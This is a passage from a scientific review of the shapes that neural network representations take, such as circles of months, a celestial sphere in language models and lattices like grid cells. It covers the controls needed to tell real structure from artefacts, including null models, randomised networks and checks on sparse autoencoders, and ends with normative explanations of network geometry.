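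The prediction is computed from the same counts as the vectors, after averaging the associations of all pairs of months with the same gap between them. It is a theorem that symmetric counts produce circles, so the score measures how closely the real counts follow the symmetry. They follow it well but not perfectly. The two eigenvalues of the first circle would be equal if the symmetry were exact, but they were 2.17 and 1.59.

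Musical chords have a richer symmetry. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Twelve moves shift all the notes of a chord by the same number of semitones, and another twelve turn the chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. For any two chords, exactly one of these 24 moves turns the first into the second. Storan and colleagues made a table of how often chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Imposing the full symmetry on the table reduced its independent entries from 300 to 19, and these still explained 82% of its variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

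The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles in the same plane. In the strongest plane, moving up by one semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Moving up by a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, which produces the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes, the average cosines were 0.94 and 0.80.

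Symmetry alone would also allow a circle in semitone order. Bach's chord counts put the circle of fifths first, so the prediction depends on both the group and the data. Other researchers had already found this circle in embeddings trained on popular songs, so the derivation explains a known result. The researchers who derived it also made a forecast, using half of the chorales to predict the vectors from the other half. With 12 chorales, the symmetric table reached a cosine of 0.89. Matching that with the raw counts took about 50 chorales.

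The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. The researchers chose the layer where the pattern was especially strong and estimated the similarities from the network's own activity. The result is evidence that the network's similarities have the musical symmetry, but not that the chord counts caused that symmetry.

### Stars on a sphere

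The theory also addresses a more surprising shape, a map of the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven openly available models the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Orion Nebula. Each name appeared in 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then used linear regression to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere from the first few principal components of each model's activity, leaving that object out of the fit.

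In six of the seven models, the best layers explained up to 65–85% of the variation in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, random guessing would give a median error of about 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The team also considered whether the models might use a flat star chart. A flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which separates objects on either side of the cut, but the models' activity showed no such separation.

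The map depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied sentences and kept the types that gave better results. With general sentences such as "X is known for", the map almost vanished from the first eight components. The map's purpose is also unclear, since GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the weakest map, could still place more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for their coordinates. The researchers ended by asking whether word co-occurrence could explain their finding.

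Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activity to answer that question. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, their coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier modes on a sphere. There are three harmonics of degree 1, five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3, and harmonics of higher degree vary more finely across the sky. The three of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates of a point, so plotting them gives the sphere that the first team found. The table lists the share of the variation in similarity that the angle explains, and the degree that best matches each successive component.

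| Model | Share explained by angle | Degrees of successive components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 1 1 1 2 1 2 2 2 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 1 1 1 2 1 2 2 3 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | 1 1 1 2 1 2 2 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | No clear order |

They count the first five models as clear cases and Mixtral as borderline. Extra components of degree 1 appear partly because the models also separate stars from constellations. In Mistral Large 2, the degree-1 pattern matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. For degree 2, the values were 0.73 and 0.17.

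The degree-2 patterns were a new prediction, but not a very risky one, because they would be absent only if similarity fell off exactly as the cosine of the angle. The order of the degrees is more informative, because it requires similarity to change gradually across the sky. Even in the clearest case, the angle leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

To connect the map to text, Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 24 old astronomy books. They kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear close together on the page. Vectors from these books matched the true positions with a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because they selected the books for this relation, the match shows that such texts exist, but not that the models learned their maps from them.

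The selected books contain 131,000 words and only 39 objects with enough mentions. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a pattern as clear as Mistral's. A language model's training data could easily include that much. But the 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such relation, probably because names such as Algol and Peacock usually mean something else there. To learn the map from ordinary text, a model would have to distinguish the uses that refer to the sky, which word embeddings can't do.

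### Distances along the curve

A different theory starts from the concept instead of the text. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. For the months, the distance would be the shorter way around the calendar. They make two assumptions:

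1. Each value corresponds to one direction of activity, and nearby values have nearby directions.
2. For nearby values at distance d, the cosine between their directions is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1.

The first assumption implies that the representation has the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept must form a loop. The second determines the lengths of paths along the curve. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c have a squared distance of 2 − 2c. For short steps, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. If the slope is −2, a step of 0.1 in the concept becomes a step of 0.2 in the activity, wherever it starts. Longer paths are made of many short steps, so every path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. The curve can bend in any way that preserves these lengths. Theories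 in which grid cells preserve distances impose almost the same condition on an animal's steps across the floor.

To test this, Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the curves by linking each point only to its nearest neighbours. For the days of the year in an embedding model from OpenAI, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the points were in the right order, but recent years were too far apart to match the calendar. Using a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 are almost five times as long as the nine from 1900 to 1909.

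The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, and 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. The high correlation was therefore fitted after the fact, and the theory leaves a lot of room for such fits because almost any curve preserves distances on some scale. The logarithmic scale also conflicts with the assumption that the similarity of two years depends only on the number of years between them. That assumption fits the Wikipedia counts fairly well, so perhaps recent years follow a different pattern in GPT-2's training text, or GPT-2's later layers represent them differently.

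The two theories also explain the bends differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve through more dimensions is useful because linear operations can compute more functions of the value from it. Karkada and colleagues treat the bends as shorter waves in the word statistics. Word embeddings are evidence for the second explanation, since the months still form a saddle in word2vec, which has no later layers that could use the extra dimensions. The usefulness of those dimensions might still help preserve or enlarge the bends in a transformer.

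The theories are otherwise compatible. If the months have translation symmetry and we keep a limited number of waves, the cosine between two months is a smooth function of their distance, as the second assumption requires. A cosine that decayed exactly exponentially with distance would violate this assumption, because its peak at zero is too sharp. Halving the steps along such a curve would increase its measured length by a factor of about 1.4, and the length would keep growing with every further halving. Word statistics can thus give a reason why similarity follows distance, which the theory of distances assumes.

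Distances along the curve may also matter for what a model does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, for weekdays and months, these distances correlate strongly with distances along a matching curve in the model's behaviour.

### From word vectors to transformers

Nobody has proved the co-occurrence theory for transformers. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned the statistics of word pairs before more complicated ones, so the shapes those statistics produce could form early and persist. The theory could plausibly carry over for this reason, but this doesn't establish how much later training changes the shapes.

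A transformer can also change a word's representation based on context. When the team gave Gemma only the name of a month, the vector for "May" lay away from the circle in every layer, because the word has other meanings. After the words "The month of the year is", the vector moved closer to the circle from layer to layer. A word embedding has one fixed vector for "May", so the theory cannot describe this movement. The map of the sky raises the same problem, because whether it was prominent depended on the wording of the prompt.

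Some shapes form entirely within a prompt. Park and colleagues gave language models random walks on a grid of words, and the models' representations of the words came to form the grid. Karkada and colleagues calculated the vectors their theory predicts for a grid with edges, and found the same distortion as in the models, where the centre of the grid keeps its shape but the borders bend. They suggest that the models count neighbouring words while reading the prompt and process the counts much as word2vec does. This is still a hypothesis, because they inferred the method from the final shape.

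Hierarchical categories such as animal, mammal and dog also have regular arrangements in language models, but they don't lie at equal steps on a ring, a line or a map. Karkada and colleagues list these arrangements as unexplained. Storan and colleagues say they chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these words are symmetric. They add that many families of words probably have no symmetry in their statistics.

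## How can a search report structure that is not there?

The methods that find circles, lattices and interpretable features in trained networks can also find them in noise. To measure how often this happens, researchers apply the same method to a null model, which is data or a network without the structure they are looking for. The null model should resemble the real case in every other way. Otherwise the real case may score higher because of an ordinary property, such as smoothness.

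### Noise with a high grid score

A quarter of the units in Banino and colleagues' network had higher grid scores than maps whose firing spots had been moved at random, but Sorscher and colleagues found that the units scored no higher than smoothed noise. The two null models probably give different results because they space the spots differently. Randomly moved spots can overlap or leave large gaps, whereas the peaks of smoothed noise can't be very close together. A room holds only a few such peaks, and in some maps several will be roughly equally spaced by chance.

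Three firing spots are enough to produce a hexagon in the autocorrelogram, from which researchers compute the grid score. Suppose the spots lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Six shifts of the map move one spot onto another, since each spot can move onto either of the other two. These shifts have the same length and point in directions 60 degrees apart, so the autocorrelogram has six evenly spaced peaks even though the map never repeats. This may be why Schaeffer and colleagues found high grid scores for units with triangular symmetry but no periodic pattern. They treat the number of units above the grid-score threshold as an upper bound on the number of grid cells.

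The simulated room can also create hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues (2019) point out that only certain waves fit into a finite room, and that their wavevectors form a square lattice. The ring of wavevectors that the target favours can happen to pass through six points of this lattice, and the corresponding waves then add up to a hexagonal map. Such a hexagon depends on the size of the room, so retraining the network in a slightly larger room would be a simple way to check for it.

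For a ReLU network, negative values in the noise should also be set to zero, as in the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Another check is to let the simulated animal leave the room, because a lattice determines where the next firing spots should be. When Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall, activity in Banino and colleagues' network usually froze at the values it had reached at the boundary. This is evidence against a lattice but doesn't rule one out, since a network could have a regular map inside the room and fail to update it outside.

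### Waves in any smooth sequence

Principal components turn even a random walk into regular curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that moves by a random step ξ at each time t:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t)

They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular. For a long walk of n steps, the coordinate along principal component k is then proportional to

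(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component carries a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components carry 61%, 15% and 7%. The table gives the coordinates at five moments, scaled so that the walk starts at 1 on the first component.

| Point in the walk | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| One sixth | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
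| Five sixths | −0.87 | 0.25 | 0 |
| End | −1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

A plot of the first two components shows an arch, and a plot of the second and third shows a curve that crosses itself at (0.25, 0), forming a loop. The walk itself has no loop, since the two points that meet in the plot are two thirds of the walk apart, and their distance in the full space is about 82% of the distance from start to end.

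Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched these curves closely. They also added a pull towards the origin. A stronger pull makes each point less similar to the one before it and spreads the variance more evenly over the components. When the pull is so strong that successive points are independent, no component should stand out. The few dominant waves therefore come from the similarity of neighbouring points.

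Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates principal components to Fourier modes in physical systems with translation symmetry, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on work by Shinn, warn neuroscientists that such methods pick out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

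An arch of years in a language model therefore shows little more than that the model represents nearby years similarly. A long random walk that has to return to its starting point produces a circle instead. Its principal components come in pairs of equal variance, and the first two, which form the circle, each carry 30% of the total variance. So a circle of months shows only slightly more than an arch, namely that the model represents December similarly to January as well as to November. A network can have this circle without computing with a cycle. GPT-2, for example, has the circle but can't do calendar arithmetic.

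Shuffling the names of the months is too weak a control when testing for a cycle, because it also destroys the similarity between neighbouring months. Any smooth sequence would pass the test. A better null model is a sequence that is equally smooth but open, meaning its ends don't join. In a long open random walk, the first principal component has four times the variance of the second, whereas in a closed one the two variances are equal.

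### Test inputs that hide or create a difference

Researchers often compare two networks by their Gram matrices, the tables of inner products between each network's responses to chosen inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can encode the same information equally well and still have different Gram matrices. In the paper's example, four ReLU units encode a direction on a ring. Each unit responds most strongly to one preferred direction. These directions are 90 degrees apart, and an adjustable offset φ rotates all four together.

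If the test inputs are North, East, South and West, each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0 to its opposite and sin φ cos φ to its neighbours, where φ is the offset. With an offset of zero, each direction activates one unit and neighbours have a similarity of 0, while with an offset of 45 degrees, each direction activates two units equally and neighbours have a similarity of 0.5. The geometry looks different in the two cases, even though a linear readout recovers every direction exactly in both.

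| Offset of the units | Test directions | Similarity of neighbours | Shape of the four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | North, East, South, West | 0 | Tetrahedron |
| 45° | North, East, South, West | 0.5 | Flat square, as on a circle |
| 0° | The same four, turned by 22.5° | 0.35 | Saddle |
| 45° | The same four, turned by 22.5° | 0.35 | Saddle |

A researcher using the first set of test directions might conclude that one network treats the directions as separate categories and the other places them on a circle, but the two networks look identical on the second set. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test inputs can mask or exaggerate the effect.

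They prove that the table stays the same only if turning all the inputs has the same effect as rotating all the activity vectors. A code made of one sine and one cosine meets this condition, but the ReLU code doesn't. They also show that the randomness of training, or a penalty on activity, can make the preferred directions drift, so the table keeps changing. This drift also occurs in networks trained on images. A change in the table during training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything new. The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the offset matters if North has a special role in the task.

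Testing many directions instead of four reduces the problem. One can also average the similarity over all pairs that are 90 degrees apart, which gives 0.32 for both networks. But averaging makes the table depend only on the angle between two directions. The principal components of such a table are always waves, so finding waves after averaging is not evidence of structure in the network.

### Interpretable features in random networks

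An SAE produces thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model grade them. The language model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a description. Researchers then give it other passages with some words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the marks show where the feature was active. A high score means the description fits.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to three random versions of each. In the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The third was the original network before training. In the largest model, the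 scores for the random and trained networks overlapped.

The grading can produce low scores. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred. A random network, by contrast, starts from the same vector each time a particular word appears, so an SAE can find an easily described feature for that word.

A different measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

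The result doesn't hold everywhere. Random networks scored relatively poorly among the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are rare.

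The copy that keeps its trained token vectors is especially useful for studying shapes. Word statistics alone can arrange the word vectors for the months in a circle, so the circle might also appear in this copy. If it did, the trained layers above the token vectors would not be needed to explain it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. They froze either its dictionary directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active, leaving them at their random starting values, and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones.

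| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activity explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's answers by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The milder version is only partly random, because it still allows a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs behave similarly and train in the lazy regime, where weights stay near their starting values.

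They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

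Repeating the training is an easy additional control. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs were less consistent than an older type, although they did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

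A curved shape might exist despite this inconsistency. Two SAEs could divide a circle at different points and share few directions, even though both sets of directions span the same plane. Researchers looking for shapes should check whether the plane recurs across SAEs, as well as whether the individual directions do.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

A rare accident becomes likely if a researcher makes enough attempts and reports the best one. Banino and colleagues computed each grid score by trying rings of many widths and keeping the highest score. This does not bias the comparison with noise maps if those are scored the same way. Similarly, a display of the 25 most grid-like units needs to be shown beside the 25 most grid-like noise maps from an equally large set. If noise scores followed a bell curve, the best of 512 would typically lie about three standard deviations above the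 average.

In the sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues, only one of 1,086 runs beat the reference networks. If they had published only that run, it would have looked like a success. Sorscher and colleagues claim that grids emerge robustly, which one could test by fixing a single setting in advance and counting the successes over many random starts.

Searches for circles involve similar choices. Seven points can follow one another around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction. A plot of seven unrelated vectors therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days of the week in the right order. A model with 32 layers and five principal components per layer has 320 possible plots of two components. If the plots were independent, the chance that at least one showed the right order would be 59%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance is lower,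 but a single well-ordered plot of the days is still weak evidence if somebody searched for it. Selection is a much smaller problem for the twelve months, which have about 20 million possible orders.

Fitting a projection is also a form of selection, because regression chooses the best of infinitely many planes. A high score can therefore come from the number of coordinates alone. For example, a researcher might use five coordinates to fit a circle to the averages for seven days. Over all possible orders of the days, the fit explains 83% of the variation on average, because it uses five of the six available dimensions. For twelve months, the figure is 45%.

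### Testing a circle of weekdays

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new language model arranges the days of the week in a circle and uses the circle to answer calendar questions. Before looking at the model, the researcher should choose the sentences, the layer and the score, and write down what each explanation implies. Squared distances between the average vectors for the days are convenient because they don't depend on a choice of components. The table gives their expected sizes relative to the squared distance between Monday and Tuesday.

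| Arrangement | Monday to Sunday | Monday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated vectors | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk from Monday to Sunday | 6 | 3 |
| Random walk that returns to Monday after Sunday | 1 | 2 |
| Evenly spaced circle | 1 | 5 |

The open random walk is the null model that preserves smoothness. Only the last two arrangements place Monday near Sunday and farther from Thursday. The researcher should then shuffle the names of the days and repeat the whole analysis, including any search over layers, to see how often an arbitrary order does as well.

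Held-out data can test whether the fitting itself produced the circle. A regression with five coordinates and a constant can fit six days exactly, so its fit to those six would not be evidence of a circle. The researcher could instead compute two components without Thursday, fit the circle to the other six days, and predict where Thursday lies. Repeating this for each day gives seven predictions. Using new sentences would test whether the result depends on the original wording.

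The next check is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the model. In a copy whose token vectors are also random, the vectors for the days should look unrelated. If the circle appears in a copy that keeps the trained token vectors, the model's later layers need not have created it.

Even a circle that passes all these tests might not affect the model's answers. To check, the researcher has to move the activity from Monday's position to Friday's and see whether the answers change to match. A move of the same size in a random direction serves as a comparison. Engels and colleagues made successful edits of this kind, but Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B adds calendar quantities as ordinary numbers. An intervention therefore also has to distinguish rotation around a circle from ordinary addition. For weekdays, the researcher could replace an intermediate sum of 2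 with 9. These are the same point on a circle of seven, so any difference in the model's later activity would be evidence against addition by rotation.

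## What can be predicted about a system that has no evolved function?

Testing whether a network represents weekdays as a circle is easier than searching for unknown shapes, because the researcher knows what to look for. In biology, that knowledge often comes from what a part of an organism does. If natural selection kept the part because it did this job, the part probably does it fairly well. A researcher can then work out the best way to do the job and look for signs of that solution in the organism. An explanation of a system's form as the best way to do a job under stated constraints is called a normative explanation.

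Neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, respond to edges of particular widths and orientations. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. Its units came to respond to edges much as V1 neurons do, although nobody had designed them to. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, use this case to show how two competing goals, accuracy and economy, can explain the form of a representation. They add that deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1's activity more accurately. Olshausen and Field's account of V1's function was therefore probably incomplete, and V1 is better understood as the first stage of a system that recognises objects.

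Researchers can also infer a representation's function from its geometry. For example, Dorrell and Whittington inferred from the shared orientation of a module's grid cells that these cells do more than encode position.

We know a trained network's objective exactly because its designers wrote it down, but that objective applies to the output of the whole network. A language model's designers trained it to predict the next token, and nobody assigned a function to the circle in which it represents the days of the week. Nor were the model's parts selected over many generations for doing a known job. Researchers can therefore record every step of a network's training and still not know what its parts are for, even though biologists often know what an organ is for without having observed how it evolved.

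### Training as a kind of selection

Cao and Yamins argue that training is similar enough to evolution that the same kind of explanation works for both. They compare a network's architecture to an animal's anatomy, the network's objective to a goal related to survival, and the network's learning rule to evolution together with development and learning. In both cases, many small changes improve performance at a task, and a hard task leaves few ways to succeed.

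Cao and Yamins call this last idea the contravariance principle. Task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B, which makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B. A network can tell two simple shapes apart in many ways, but there are far fewer ways to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Two systems that can both sort the photographs are therefore more likely to resemble each other, so Cao and Yamins advise researchers to start with hard, realistic tasks instead of simplified ones.

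Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects, without using any brain recordings, and compared it with neurons in monkeys. *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko's critical review of such comparisons, reports that the network's highest layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area across 1,600 images. This was about twice as much as models that had not been optimised for the task. Cao and Yamins argue that such a match would be close to a miracle if the shared task had nothing to do with it.

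*Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) turns the idea into a general strategy. Researchers train a network on a task that people perform and check whether it develops the same properties as people. If it does, the demands of the task may explain why people have those properties. The paper reports successes for vision and hearing.

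Cao and Yamins accept that the strategy can fail. A task may have several quite different solutions, and a network trained on it could find a different one from the one evolution found. They treat strong selection as a working assumption, since without it a structure may be an accident of history. With artificial networks, we can check how many solutions a task has by training repeatedly. Networks solve modular addition, a simple task, in several ways, as the contravariance principle would lead us to expect.

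### Fitting without design

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, also compare training with evolution. Both processes keep whatever works, without any understanding of why it works. With enough parameters and examples, a network can handle new cases by interpolating between cases it has already seen. Researchers may then mistake the trained network for an elegant design.

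Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 902 units and about 180,600 weights, which they trained on 10,000 points from a sine curve between x = −5 and x = 5. The network predicted new points in this range as well as the true formula. It failed outside the range, up to x = 15 in either direction. In a second experiment, the data followed the sine curve only in the middle and a random path on both sides. The same kind of network fitted the whole curve equally well. They conclude that one could find something like a sine in the first network only because they had put it into the training data.

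Hasson and colleagues make the same point about FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. FaceNet turns each photograph into a list of 128 numbers. The distances between these lists mainly reflect how real faces vary, so Hasson and colleagues warn against treating the geometry as an intrinsic property of the network. They expect that the same network would recognise East Asian faces poorly if its training set had left them out.

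On this view, predicting a network's geometry requires studying its data, not asking what each part is for. The theory of the months fits this approach because it needs only word counts. Modular addition is a harder case for the view of Hasson and colleagues. Its symbols are arbitrary, so at the start they have no neighbours to interpolate between, yet networks learn a short formula that also works for unseen pairs. In a sense, the waves still come from the data, since one can derive them from the statistics of the addition table. Blind fitting can therefore produce something that looks designed when the data follow a simple rule.

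### History as evidence

Elber-Dorozko thinks that researchers claim a shared history too easily. Suppose a scientist sees a light bulb for the first time and notices that it gives off heat. She builds a radiator to explain how the bulb does this. The radiator heats up just as well when connected to electricity, but she has missed the reason for the bulb's thin wire and glass casing. Someone designed the bulb to emit light, and the heat is a side effect.

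A task can also be too narrow. A network trained only to distinguish zebras from tigers might classify everything black and white as a zebra. People are unlikely to use this method because they also have to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Elber-Dorozko makes a similar objection to the 2014 study of vision, in which the network learned a restricted set of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Neither evolution nor learning optimised the brain for that task.

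Elber-Dorozko treats a system's history as one piece of evidence about how it works. A network and a brain with different histories could still use the same method, but Elber-Dorozko claims that a partial match in their activity is too weak to outweigh the evidence from history. Jonas and Kording showed that standard neuroscience methods can produce misleading evidence by applying them to a microprocessor that ran three video games. They found transistors that appeared to serve only *Donkey Kong* or only *Space Invaders*, although nobody had designed them for a particular game.

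The zebra example applies to language models. Someone who trains a small network only to add months should expect waves that repeat every 12 months. Llama-3.1-8B learned calendar questions along with many other tasks, and it reuses its base-10 addition for them. Reasoning from the month task alone therefore leads to the wrong prediction about Llama's geometry, even though the two networks can give the same answers.

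Predicting a mechanism from the job it does can still succeed when that job is sufficiently separate from others. Elber-Dorozko cites the ring attractor, a model in which activity moves around a ring of neurons to represent the direction an animal's head is facing. Modellers built it to do this job without knowing the brain's mechanism, and there is now strong evidence that part of the fly brain works this way.

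### Functions that training could confer

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but we usually count only the pumping as its function. According to the selected-effects view, which Elber-Dorozko traces to Millikan and Neander, a part's function is to produce the effects that led to its selection. Earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping, and the sound made no difference. Teleosemantic theories extend this idea to meaning, holding that what a representation is about depends on what it has the function of indicating.

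There is a good case for applying this view to training. Gradient descent strengthens a weight because a small increase in it would lower the loss. If a part of the network grew because its effect on the output lowered the loss, that effect explains why the part is there, much as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Weight decay strengthens the case because it shrinks weights that the loss gradient doesn't maintain. If it shrinks an unused weight by 0.01% per step, only 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps. A structure that stays large throughout a long training run has therefore probably been useful.

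We can test such a claim in a way we can't test most evolved functions. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the vectors for numbers contained one frequency that the later layers didn't use. A researcher could remove that frequency from copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If removing it raised the loss early on but not later, the frequency would resemble an organ that has lost its use. If removing it never raised the loss, the frequency would be more like the sound of the heart, a by-product that never had a use.

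However, gradient descent adjusts every weight at once rather than selecting among rival circles or lattices, and several effects of the same weights can contribute to one update. On the selected-effects view, a group of weights can therefore have a function even if the shape formed by their activity has none. The shape might be a side effect of a useful computation. To find out, we would have to change the shape while preserving the rest of the computation.

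### Does the function fix the geometry?

To derive a representation's shape from the network's task, we also need to know that the task requires that shape. Suppose a network receives the coordinates of four compass points, stores them in two hidden units and outputs them again. North is at (1, 0), East at (0, 1), South at (−1, 0) and West at (0, −1). If we triple the first unit's incoming weights and divide its readout weights by three, the output stays the same. But North and South are now 6 apart in the hidden layer while East and West are still 2 apart, so the four points lie on an ellipse instead of a circle.

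Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general rule for linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers. For any invertible matrix g,

(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so we can transform the hidden activity by g and undo the change at the readout. Attention has a similar freedom. Each attention score is the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key. If we stretch all queries along one axis and shrink all keys along it by the same factor, every score stays the same, but the distances among the queries and among the keys change.

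Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal* (first published in 2025), show that two linear networks with two layers of weights can compute the same function with different geometries, or different functions with similar geometries. But they also found that networks have much less freedom if they must be robust to random errors in their weights, and such networks have to use representations specific to the task.

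A single hidden unit shows why errors in the weights would have this effect. Let its incoming weight be g and its readout weight 1/g, so that the output equals the input. If each weight has a small random error with variance s², an input of 1 produces an output error with variance of about

s²(g² + 1/g²)

This is 2s² for g = 1 but 9.1s² for g = 3. Errors also make unused activity harmful, because a unit whose readout weight should be zero now affects the output. Stretched representations and activity that the task doesn't need therefore both make the network less robust.

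Theiss and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, including ReLU networks. They divide the Gram matrix into an essential part, from features the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from features that cancel out or never reach the output. Scaling can make the auxiliary part dominate. If the network has enough spare units and the inputs have enough dimensions, as images usually do, the network's table of similarities can match almost any other table while its function stays the same. To bring the correlation between the two tables as close to 1 or −1 as we like, 189 units beyond the minimum are enough for 20 test images, and 4,949 are enough for 100.

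These theorems show that such networks exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also concern comparisons between tables of similarities, whereas Yamins and colleagues compared their network with the brain using linear regression. Regression can compensate for rescaled units, so only the freedom to add features is a serious problem for their result.

A rule that keeps the weights small can remove much of this freedom. The strength of a ReLU feature's contribution to the output is the length of its incoming weight vector (including the bias) times its readout weight. Suppose this strength must be 4. A length of 2 and a readout weight of 2 give a sum of squares of 8, whereas 1 and 4 give 17. The sum is smallest when the two factors are equal. The feature's activity is then twice that of a feature with strength 1, so the feature counts four times as much in the Gram matrix. This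 explains how features are weighted under the minimum-norm rule of Theiss and colleagues. Under their conditions, the rule also removes the auxiliary part.

The penalty on weights plays the same role as the penalty on neural activity in the account of V1. Researchers can read a network's penalties from its training code, whereas biologists have to estimate which ones mattered during evolution. A normative explanation of a network should therefore be based on the best solution given those penalties. Whether training comes close to that solution is a separate question.

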